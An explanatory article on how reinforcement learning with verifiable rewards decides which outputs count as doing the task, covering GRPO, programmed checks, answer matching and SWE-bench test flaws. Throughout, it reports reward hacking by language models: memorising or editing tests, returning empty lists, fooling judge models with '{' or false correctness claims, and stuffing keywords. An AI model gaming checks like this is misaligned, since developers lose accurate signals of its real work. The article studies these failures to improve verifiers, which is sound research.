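# How designers decide which outputs count as doing the task when a verifier sets the reward

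## What must a verifier decide before it pays a reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by scoring their outputs with an automatic check and making the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known result or run code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models. The usual method of learning from human preferences trains a second neural network to predict human ratings. *Tulu 3* replaces that network with a fixed function that gives a set reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise.

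Someone has to decide beforehand which outputs count as correct. This takes little thought for a school arithmetic problem with one numerical answer, but most requests are looser. Suppose a shop asks for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. Many different programs would satisfy the shop, including some that nobody there had thought of. Others would pass an automatic check but be useless. The task boundary is the line between outputs that attempt the intended task and outputs that do not, and anyone who sets up RLVR draws one, deliberately or by default.

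### From prompt to update

The model being trained, called the policy, produces several outputs for each prompt, which differ because sampling involves chance. The verifier (a program, a proof checker or another language model acting as a judge) gives each output a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

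*Tulu 3* applies this loop to roughly 30,000 prompts: grade-school word problems, harder math problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For the word problems, the verifier extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the answer key, so the text before that number doesn't affect the reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, made the approach widely known. The policy produced 16 outputs for each question. The verifier compared final answers with known ones, or ran code on a fixed set of test cases. Outputs that put their reasoning inside designated tags earned a second reward of equal weight. During training, average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this part of the training because it had seen policies learn to exploit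 them, and much of RLVR's appeal comes from the hope that a plain program is harder to fool.

The algorithm behind these results is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others in its group:

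$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the output gets the same advantage, so one fault that loses a program its reward lowers the advantage of every line.

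Suppose a group of eight programs is sampled for the customer-list prompt, and the verifier runs three tests that the policy can read. Two programs remove duplicates properly. A third is a lookup table that recognises the three test lists, returns a stored answer for each, and does nothing useful with any other list. All three pass and earn 1. The other five fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing program about −0.77.

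The lookup table is therefore reinforced exactly as much as the two programs that do the task. Now suppose that four of the five failures are nonsense and the fifth is a good program that returns the right customers in an order the tests don't accept. Its advantage is also −0.77, so training discourages it as strongly as the nonsense. A verifier that rewarded exactly what the shop wanted would also have rewarded three programs in this group, but with the reordering program in place of the lookup table. That swap would lower the lookup table's advantage by about two and raise the reordering program's by the same amount.

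A program's advantage also depends on the rest of its group. If the lookup table were the only program to pass, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a bogus solution most strongly on prompts where the policy produces nothing better. If the verifier rejects the only good program in a group and the other seven fail, all eight rewards are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such groups give no learning signal. It also concludes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

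### What the designer wants and what the verifier pays for

For a prompt $x$, the intended set $I(x)$ contains the outputs that the designer would accept on full reflection, and the accepted set $V(x)$ contains the outputs that the verifier rewards. The mismatch between them consists of two kinds of error. A false positive is an output in $V(x)$ but outside $I(x)$, like the lookup table. A false negative is an output in $I(x)$ but outside $V(x)$, like the program with the unexpected order. Gupta and Joshi give a smaller example of a false negative, in which a checker that compares strings may accept only one of "1/2" and "0.5", although they are the same number.

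Anyone can check whether an output belongs to $V(x)$ by running the verifier, but whether it belongs to $I(x)$ depends on a judgment the designer may not have made yet. Alibaba's Qwen team observe in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission, and they conclude that every verifier is a proxy for intent. What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that a right answer based on flawed steps is a false positive if the designer cares about valid reasoning, but a success if only the answer matters.

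False positives also come about in different ways. A program may pass because no test happens to include the case on which it breaks. Its fault is an ordinary bug. The lookup table passes because it goes around the task altogether. That is reward hacking, gaining reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and the Qwen team treat it as a special kind of false positive in which the policy actively exploits an opening. Both programs sit in the same region of the diagram, outside $I(x)$ and inside $V(x)$, yet a designer would want to respond to them differently: by helping the buggy program improve and by discouraging the lookup table outright. (How often verifiers err matters less for learning than whether the policy can exploit the error.)

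### Gate and score

That difference calls for a distinction which pass and fail do not supply. A success does the intended task. An honest failure tries to do it and falls short. An off-task output does not try, whatever score it gets. One way to keep these apart on paper is to write the reward as a product:

$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\, s(x,y)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if output $y$ is an honest attempt at the task in prompt $x$, and 0 if it is off-task. The score $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the attempt succeeds. Few verifiers compute the two factors separately, but the formula is useful because designers have to decide both what counts as an attempt and how well it succeeds. A pass/fail check combines these two judgments into a single number.

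That number can reward an off-task output. The lookup table has $g = 0$, so the product is 0, but the tests check only results and give it 1. The number also fails to separate genuine attempts that fail from off-task outputs that fail. A program with one wrong comparison and a program that does nothing both get 0. The product alone doesn't fix this, because a genuine attempt with $s = 0$ also gets 0. To separate the two, a designer must give partial credit for genuine attempts that fail or penalize off-task outputs.

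In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. They used GRPO to train question-answering models under two rewards. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the binary reward, the models soon almost stopped admitting uncertainty. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents gave wrong answers 39.5% of the time under the binary reward and 19.4% under the three-valued one. Correct answers also fell, from 60.3% to 56.6%. The designer has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile, which depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

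The same arithmetic applies to a group of eight outputs in which three succeed, two admit uncertainty and three are wrong. With the binary reward, the two admissions have an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong answers. Using −1 instead of 0 as the lower reward doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards. With the three-valued reward, the admissions have an advantage of 0, the wrong answers about −1.15 and the successes about +1.15.

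Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used a reward close to the literal product. They multiplied a learned reward model's score by a second network's estimate that the response was genuine, having trained this second network, the auditor, against a policy whose only task was to find exploits. On programming tasks with visible tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the tests in 56.9% of cases. Gating the reward with the auditor's estimate reduced this to 18.4%, and the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. In this experiment, then, the gate reduced gaming without reducing ability, though a good deal of gaming remained. A low estimate from the auditor lowers the reward only when the reward model's score is positive,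 because multiplying a negative score by a small number moves it up towards zero.

### Six outputs for one request

Six outputs that a policy might plausibly produce suggest that even the simple-looking customer-list prompt needs these decisions. The table compares two verifiers on those outputs. The first checks that the returned list contains no repeated entries. The second runs tests that require exact lists, with the first copy of each customer in the original order.

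| Output | Honest attempt? | In the intended set? | "No repeats" check | Exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of each customer, in the original order | Yes | Yes, on the ordinary reading | Pays | Pay |
| Removes duplicates and sorts the list | Yes | Only if order is unimportant | Pays | Refuse, unless the expected list is already in sorted order |
| Returns an empty list | No | No | Pays | Refuse |
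| Memorises the test cases | No | No | Pays | Pay |
| Edits the tests | No | No | Pays, if the policy can change the check | Pay, if the policy can change them |
| Reports that "duplicate" is unclear | Yes | Disputable | Refuses | Refuse |

A verifier may have to choose between two readings of a request, even for a short programming task. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 such tasks, includes one that asks for a function to remove all elements that occur more than once. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses it as an example of an unclear request, since [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] could become either [4, 3, 5] or [3]. In *CoMem* (2026), a study of how coding models can learn from earlier failures, the evaluation of such a task required [1, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Three competing methods failed it, one with a program that kept the first copy of every value. Rejecting that program is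 defensible, because the wording leans towards dropping repeated values entirely.

A small change of wording makes both readings reasonable. For a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instruction as "remove duplicate occurrences" in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program could return [1, 3, 5] by removing every value that appears more than once, or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] by keeping one copy of each. The shop obviously needs the second, because the first would delete real customers who were listed twice. But that inference depends on knowing what customer lists are for, which isn't in the prompt.

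A program that sorts the list plainly attempts the task, so it passes the gate, and the remaining question is how to score it. Sorting does no harm to a mailing list, but a sorted waiting list no longer shows who is next. The shop didn't specify an order in its request, so the exact tests in the table impose a requirement that the policy could only guess.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a well-known earlier case of a program passing its tests by returning an empty list. GenProg, software that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, was trying to fix a broken sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which is never out of order. An empty list would also pass a check for duplicate customers, because it contains none.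 In another experiment in the collection, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct outputs, after which the test function gave perfect scores to it and every competing program.

Coding agents now memorise and edit tests often enough that these behaviours have their own benchmarks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in an environment where both behaviours were easy. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that works on AI risk, describes both as frequent in current agents. The Qwen team reviewed one of their models' attempts at software-repair tasks and found overfitting to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts and tampering with tests in 3.69%. In their environment, which they had already hardened, these attempts passed less often than average (51.62% and 47.29%, against 59.99%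 overall). A policy can thus produce off-task behaviour well before that behaviour raises its reward, and a verifier that records only passes will miss most of it. The line between clever special-casing and cheating is also open to dispute.

The last row is the most awkward case. A reply that asks what "duplicate" means contains no function, so it fails every test, even though a careful contractor might begin by asking, because two records with the same name and different e-mail addresses could be one customer or two. Yang and colleagues describe how code generation forces a model to settle on one implementation without asking, and a pass/fail reward adds to that pressure. Rewarding every such question would be no better. The same researchers found that models catch many real ambiguities but also flag ambiguity where there is none, so a policy could earn the reward by asking about everything.

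A designer could prevent most of these problems by accepting only outputs that look like known good solutions, but the verifier would then reject good solutions that are unusual. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts, retells one example, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players conventionally made that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some observers suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. No one had to decide whether Move 37 was a real attempt to play Go, because the rules define both a legal move and a win, whereas a request about customers comes with no such rules.

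Designers have no rulebook that defines which outputs count, so they use five methods, alone or in combination. A programmed check tests for a property, such as having no repeated entries, and rewards any output that has it. A reference solution is an answer or program known to be acceptable, and the verifier compares each output with it. Examples and tests specify the right result for some inputs and leave the policy to infer the rest. A formal specification states in logical terms what must hold for every input, so that a proof checker can confirm that a program complies. A human or machine judge reads the output and decides whether it meets the intent of the request.

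## What can a programmed check of an output establish?

A predicate check is a programmed yes-or-no test of a property of the output. Some predicates concern form, such as whether an answer sits inside the required tags, runs to more than 200 words or mentions a keyword three times. Others concern what a program may do or touch, so a check can reject code that imports a banned library, or compare every file the policy should not change with an earlier copy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called IFBench from 58 constraints on form and wording, such as using two statements for every question. They kept only constraints that a Python function could easily test, which leaves out much of what people ask for, such as a friendly tone. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a method for training models to follow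 instructions. It uses programs to check the constraints that a rule can capture and a trained classifier for the rest.

A predicate check takes very little compute and gives the same verdict every time. What a designer can conclude from that verdict depends on how the property it tests relates to the task. A property is necessary if every acceptable output has it, and sufficient if every output that has it is acceptable. Properties that are easy to check with a program are usually necessary at best.

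### Checking the customer list

Suppose the shop's list reads Cleo, Ana, Ben, Ana. The "no repeats" check lets through a list with only Ben, and also an empty list. Adding a check that every customer still appears rules out both. Together, these two checks still let through Cleo, Ana, Ben and an invented Dora, so the designer also needs a check that every name on the new list was on the old one. Exactly six lists pass all three checks, one for each order of the three names.

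If the shop doesn't care about order, the three checks together are now enough for this list. If the designer still adds a check that the names stay in their original order, four of the six lists fail, including the alphabetical one, although the shop never mentioned order. The two that still pass keep different copies of Ana, so even the extra check doesn't narrow the output to one list.

In general, let $P_j$ be the set of outputs that pass check $j$. If every check is necessary, then

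$$I(x) \subseteq P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_k = V(x)$$

and the verifier produces no false negatives. Each further necessary check can only remove unacceptable outputs. A check that isn't necessary cuts into $I(x)$, and a designer who keeps adding checks to catch cheats can easily add one by mistake. Even a jointly sufficient set covers only the lists on which it runs. The lookup table described earlier returns a correct list for every test case, so it passes all of these checks.

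A designer can check for missing and surplus conditions together. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) does this for models that write vehicle-routing programs, which find the cheapest way for vehicles to serve a set of customers. The usual check compares the cost of the program's best plan with the known optimum. A program that omits a constraint, or adds one nobody stated, can pass if that constraint does not affect the best plan. The improved verifier therefore also tests the program on some valid plans, which it should accept, and some plans that break exactly one constraint, which it should reject. A model trained with both kinds of check solved 93.00% of the benchmark's problems at the first attempt.

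### A failure disproves, a pass doesn't certify

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a verifier one-sided if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. One of their examples is ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out which features belong to which house. Their checker tested whether an answer had the right format and used permitted values, but not whether it fit the clues. A correct answer must meet both of the tested conditions, so every answer the checker rejected was wrong. But 73.0% of the answers it accepted from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were also wrong, as were 77.5% of those it accepted from an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO would reward all of these wrong answers as if they were correct.

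Their training rule, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), gives no reward for passing. It only makes refused outputs less likely, by minimising a loss for each refused output $y$:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gives the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The pressure on an output weakens as its probability falls below the original level.

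When training makes failed outputs less likely, the freed probability may go to new kinds of failure if every output in the group failed. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that passed, and skips groups in which none did. In the earlier group of eight programs, three passed, so each of the five failures gets a weight of 3/8. The lookup table no longer gets its advantage of +1.29, though it can still gain indirectly when probability moves away from the failures. The good program with the unexpected order fares no better than before, because NOPO treats every rejected output as a real failure, which is right only if each check is necessary.

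The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The training reward came from about two public tests per problem, and the final scoring used about twelve. Each figure is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in the given number of attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
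| Before training | 25.04 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

On ZebraLogic, the same model's 16-attempt score rose from 71.25% to 74.38% with GRPO and to 79.37% with NOPO. The model was trained and tested on the same problems in these runs, although training used only the partial checks. NOPO also did better than GRPO on new problems. After training on CodeContests, the model averaged 29.49% on three other programming benchmarks with NOPO and 23.30% with GRPO, compared with 23.66% before training.

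GRPO is much better on a single attempt, so a developer who shows users one answer would probably prefer it here, even though it rewards some wrong programs. NOPO is useful when something else can pick the right answer from many attempts, but it also needs a verifier that catches a fair share of errors. On olympiad mathematics, where the model checked its own work and flagged only 9–13% of wrong answers, NOPO scored 0.89 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 0.45 below it with the larger. Long training on failures alone can make outputs increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues used versions saved before that happened.

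*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when a verifier accepts every correct output, the training logs can't in general show which accepted outputs are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong, so training produces the same logs in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer false positives without also risking correct outputs. NOPO's gains are therefore experimental, not guaranteed. On CodeContests, it reduced the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it.

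The missing information has to come from outside the check, for instance from an audit of some accepted outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such an audit in a training run, where a model judge examined submissions that had passed the tests. Those it classified as successful hacks got zero reward.

### Looking for holes

Before training begins, designers can also search for wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. Software testers use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs to see where it breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers to look for these false positives. For each of three kinds of task (arithmetic problems, tool calls in the data format JSON, and short Python functions), Ray wrote one verifier with common mistakes and one stricter verifier. A generator then produced outputs already known to be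 right or wrong, including answers that contradicted themselves and calls that named the wrong tool. An output that the careless verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects shows the designer where to look for a mistake in the careless verifier.

Over ten runs, the careless verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong functions, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about verifiers in actual use, because Ray planted the mistakes and designed the outputs to expose them. The effect of each repair is more informative. A tool-call verifier that looked only for the required fields accepted 87.4% of wrong calls. This fell to 37.4% when it also checked the tool's name and the argument values, to 12.4% when it also rejected extra fields and duplicate keys, and to zero when it also rejected any call embedded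 in other text.

Whether that last repair is right depends on what will read the call. How an output will be used also matters when interpreting Ray's test of math-verify, an open-source answer checker. The checker accepted 10 of 60 outputs labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value in ordinary text but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's format required. A designer who cares only about the value might well accept them.

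Ray's simulated searches usually found a hole within two tries, but they were limited to a fixed set of templates and trained no language model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on programming tasks, setting the reward with either the sparse original tests or about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems than one trained with the original tests. The share of rewarded outputs that were false positives didn't grow during training, and the same wrong outputs had appeared before training. A hole that the policy only finds by accident may therefore do little harm, at least for small models and short runs.

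Designers of tests for stronger coding agents assume that an agent may try to exploit weaknesses in the tests. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, treat every submission as potentially hostile and guard against four kinds of shortcut. An agent might tamper with the grader, so the verifier rebuilds the program from its source and denies it access to the score and the expected outputs. It might memorise expected outputs, so the verifier uses hidden or altered cases. It might delegate the work to an existing program, so the verifier scans for foreign code and watches for hand-offs. Finally, it might pass the checks without doing the work, which the designers guard against through their choice of checks. For example, the tests of an interpreter for the programming language Lua include programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter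 that runs every program to the end fails.

Zeng and colleagues' optimisation tasks show how two weak checks can be stronger together. The agent must make a library faster without changing its output. Leaving the code alone preserves the output, and a function that does nothing is fast, but neither passes both checks. A cache that returned stored results for repeated inputs did once pass both, making one function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They found this problem by attacking their own verifiers, and stopped it by varying the inputs on every timed call. They tested each new check on the reference solutions as well as on the attack, which helps avoid rejecting legitimate solutions.

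Audits of environments still miss some flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), the report on a system trained as organisations of agents, records 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run, although the developers had audited the environments beforehand. In some environments, the agents could look up the answer, for instance in a project's version history.

### When the constraint displaces the request

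Instruction following provides the clearest evidence that models learn to pass programmed checks and neglect the rest of the task. Pyatkin and colleagues added checkable constraints to ordinary requests and used GRPO to reward models for satisfying them. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, an older benchmark, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraints it had not seen in training.

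The gain came partly from outputs that met the constraints but answered the requests less well. When GPT-4.1 judged how well the outputs answered the requests with the constraints removed, it rated the outputs from before training higher. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When one request asked for the most profitable price for a shop's flowers and required certain keywords, the model just repeated the keywords. *Tulu 3* had already reported models that met the constraints but produced no meaningful content.

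Training a model to pass a programmed check can make its answers worse, even on tasks where it already passed with better ones. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models trained in five configurations on difficult constraints, such as starting each word of a summary with the next letter of the alphabet. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The difficulty of the constraints might seem to explain the lower ratings, but quality also fell by 1.26 points among outputs that satisfied the constraint both before and after training. For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code in which no word appeared more than five times. The original model gave a three-sentence explanation that passed. After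 training, its whole answer was "config", which also passed.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in current frontier models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to one request was rated 9.33. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little except five digits, and the rating fell to 2.00. The cause is less certain here because this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

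Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, used trap instructions to measure how often a model satisfies a check without doing the task. One instruction asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a model falls into the trap if it returns the word "title" in brackets. When only scripts checked the outputs during training, the model fell into up to 65.7% of the traps. In their main comparison, adding a language model that checked whether the response met the request's intent reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

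Two remedies recovered the quality but gave up more than half of the original improvement in constraint satisfaction. Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model, which raised the reward for constraint-satisfying outputs that it scored highly and lowered it for the others. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30. Yoon and colleagues instead gave a bonus to outputs that the original model would find reasonably probable as answers to the request alone. This raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, with quality at 4.59. They had to cap the permitted probability because rewarding it directly led one model to repeat itself, increasing its average output from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The size of the losses in constraint satisfaction suggests that much of the original improvement had come from outputs that neglected the request.

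Programmed checks are still useful alongside other signals. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained with programmed checks alone scored 74.7% on IFEval, one trained with a language-model judge alone scored 76.2%, and one trained with both scored 84.5%.

### Where predicates serve well

Predicates work best when the rules of a task fully define success and a program can check all of them. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments, includes Sudoku, where a short program can check a completed grid against the rules without solving the puzzle. Another environment picks a function, gives the policy its derivative to integrate, and checks whether the answer matches the original function. In both cases checking is much easier than solving. The Sudoku check also accepts any valid grid, regardless of how the policy found it.

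Even when a task has fixed rules, a checker that covers only some of them can accept wrong answers. ZebraLogic puzzles have definite answers too, but about three quarters of the accepted ones were wrong because the checker left out the clues. A checker can also test unfinished attempts. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) checks the board after every move and reports which rule is broken and where. A designer could use these reports to give partial credit. A broken rule shows that the attempt has gone wrong, but a partly filled board that breaks no rule may still have no solution.

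Predicates are also useful for conditions that an output must meet whatever else it contains. If another program will read the output as JSON, invalid JSON is useless, so the verifier can safely reject it before the content is checked. As with Sudoku, a few short checks can decide whether a returned customer list is right, once the shop has said whether order matters and when two records belong to the same customer.

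## What does a reference solution rule in and rule out?

A program can check a Sudoku grid against the rules of the puzzle, but most mathematics problems don't come with rules that a short program can apply to an answer. The designer therefore gives the verifier a reference solution and a way to compare outputs with it. If $r$ is the reference and $\sim$ means that the comparison treats two outputs as the same, then

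$$V(x) = \{\,y : y \sim r\,\}$$

The reference fixes only one member of the accepted set, and the comparison decides about every other output.

### Matching an answer with a key

Suppose the key to a probability problem is 1/2, and the policy's output ends "so the probability is 0.5." An answer checker usually handles this in three steps. Extraction picks out the part of the output that counts as the answer, such as the last number or the contents of a marked box. Normalisation removes differences in presentation, such as spaces or the full stop. Equivalence testing compares what remains with the key. A string comparison rejects 0.5. A numerical comparison accepts the answer if the two values are close enough. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions is zero, so it can also match $\sqrt{8}$ with $2\sqrt{2}$.

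A mistake at any step can change the reward. If the output ended "0.5, by step 2", a checker that took the last number would compare 2 with the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four configurations of widely used checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 of them from existing mathematics datasets, with 43 transformations. Some of these transformations preserve meaning by construction, so a checker that accepts the original but rejects the rewrite has made an error, and nobody needs to judge the case. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each checker accepted.

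| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX (a typesetting language) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

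Few of these failures involved hard mathematics. Both configurations of math-verify accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but refused the same fraction with a full stop after it. The string normaliser refused 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the plain-expression configuration refused 19.1%. These rates don't show how often the checkers refuse real outputs, because models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions. For example, a policy that never ends its answers with a full stop won't trigger the most common fault.

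The cascade accepted every equivalent answer that it managed to process, but its numerical test also accepts wrong answers if their relative difference from the key is at most $10^{-4}$. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more, since 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. That tolerance is suitable for a measured length but too loose for a problem about counting arrangements.

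What counts as equivalent therefore depends on the question as well as the numbers. If an exercise says "simplify 12/36", the reference answer is 1/3, but a checker that compares values will also accept 12/36, so a policy could earn the reward by copying the fraction from the prompt. Some differences in form are matters of convention. Xin doesn't count it as an error when a checker rejects an answer because it includes a unit or starts with "The answer is", since designers can reasonably disagree about whether to allow these.

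### Rules, models and a comparison that the policy can fool

A designer can keep adding rules to recognize equivalent forms of the reference answer, or ask a language model whether the output matches it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first on fixed outputs and then in training. For the first comparison, they collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label each one as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000.

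A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Three popular rule-based checkers had precision above 99% but average recall of only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall was 78% on the hardest dataset and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the models that wrote the answers became stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers have more complicated forms.

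Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier. A rule-based checker, math-verify, examines each answer first, and a language model rechecks the answers it rejects. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each verifier. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time.

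The researchers then fine-tuned the hybrid's model on verification. On answers that math-verify rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it gave worse results than the original model when used to set rewards in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier marked as matching the key. The best benchmark average in that run was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone, and performance later collapsed.

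The reference answers in that run were no worse than before. The comparison failed, because the verifier accepted "{", which isn't equivalent to any of them. To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of bogus answer. Of the bogus answers that began with an assertion that the answer was correct, their own verifier accepted 21.7% before fine-tuning and 35.0% after.

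Two other trained verifiers show that accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a verifier is fooled. On the answers that math-verify rejected, both had a precision of 0.90, and general-verifier had higher recall than xVerify-3B, 0.86 against 0.78. Yet general-verifier accepted the bogus assertions 22.1% of the time, and xVerify-3B only 0.2%. This is probably partly because general-verifier writes out its reasoning before it decides, so a misleading phrase can steer the reasoning, while xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

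Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' verifier also accepted a lone symbol in 23.6% of probes, although the policy never exploited this in training. They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. If so, the lack of exploitation by one policy doesn't show that the verifier is safe with a stronger one.

### When the reference is somebody's program

For software tasks, the reference is usually a patch, a set of changes to existing code. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. In each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The reference is the patch the project's developers accepted.

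A verifier could score the model's patch by its resemblance to the reference. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) points out that such a score fails every valid solution that looks different. SWE-bench runs tests instead. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, to show that the patch solved the problem. The others must pass both before and after, to show that the patch broke nothing.

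Tests can still favor the reference solution, even though any program that behaves correctly should pass them. The developer who wrote the reference patch usually wrote the tests too, to confirm that one patch. The tests can therefore require details of the patch that the problem report doesn't mention, and the model is given only the report.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks. That rate doesn't apply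 to the whole benchmark, because flawed tasks are more common among those that models fail. But the flawed tasks, about 82 in all, still make up 16% of the 500 that experts had already screened.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI called narrow tests, which require a particular implementation. One example involves pyreverse, the part of the Python code analyser pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that the diagrams left out type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declared that `a` was a string, the user wanted the diagram to show this.

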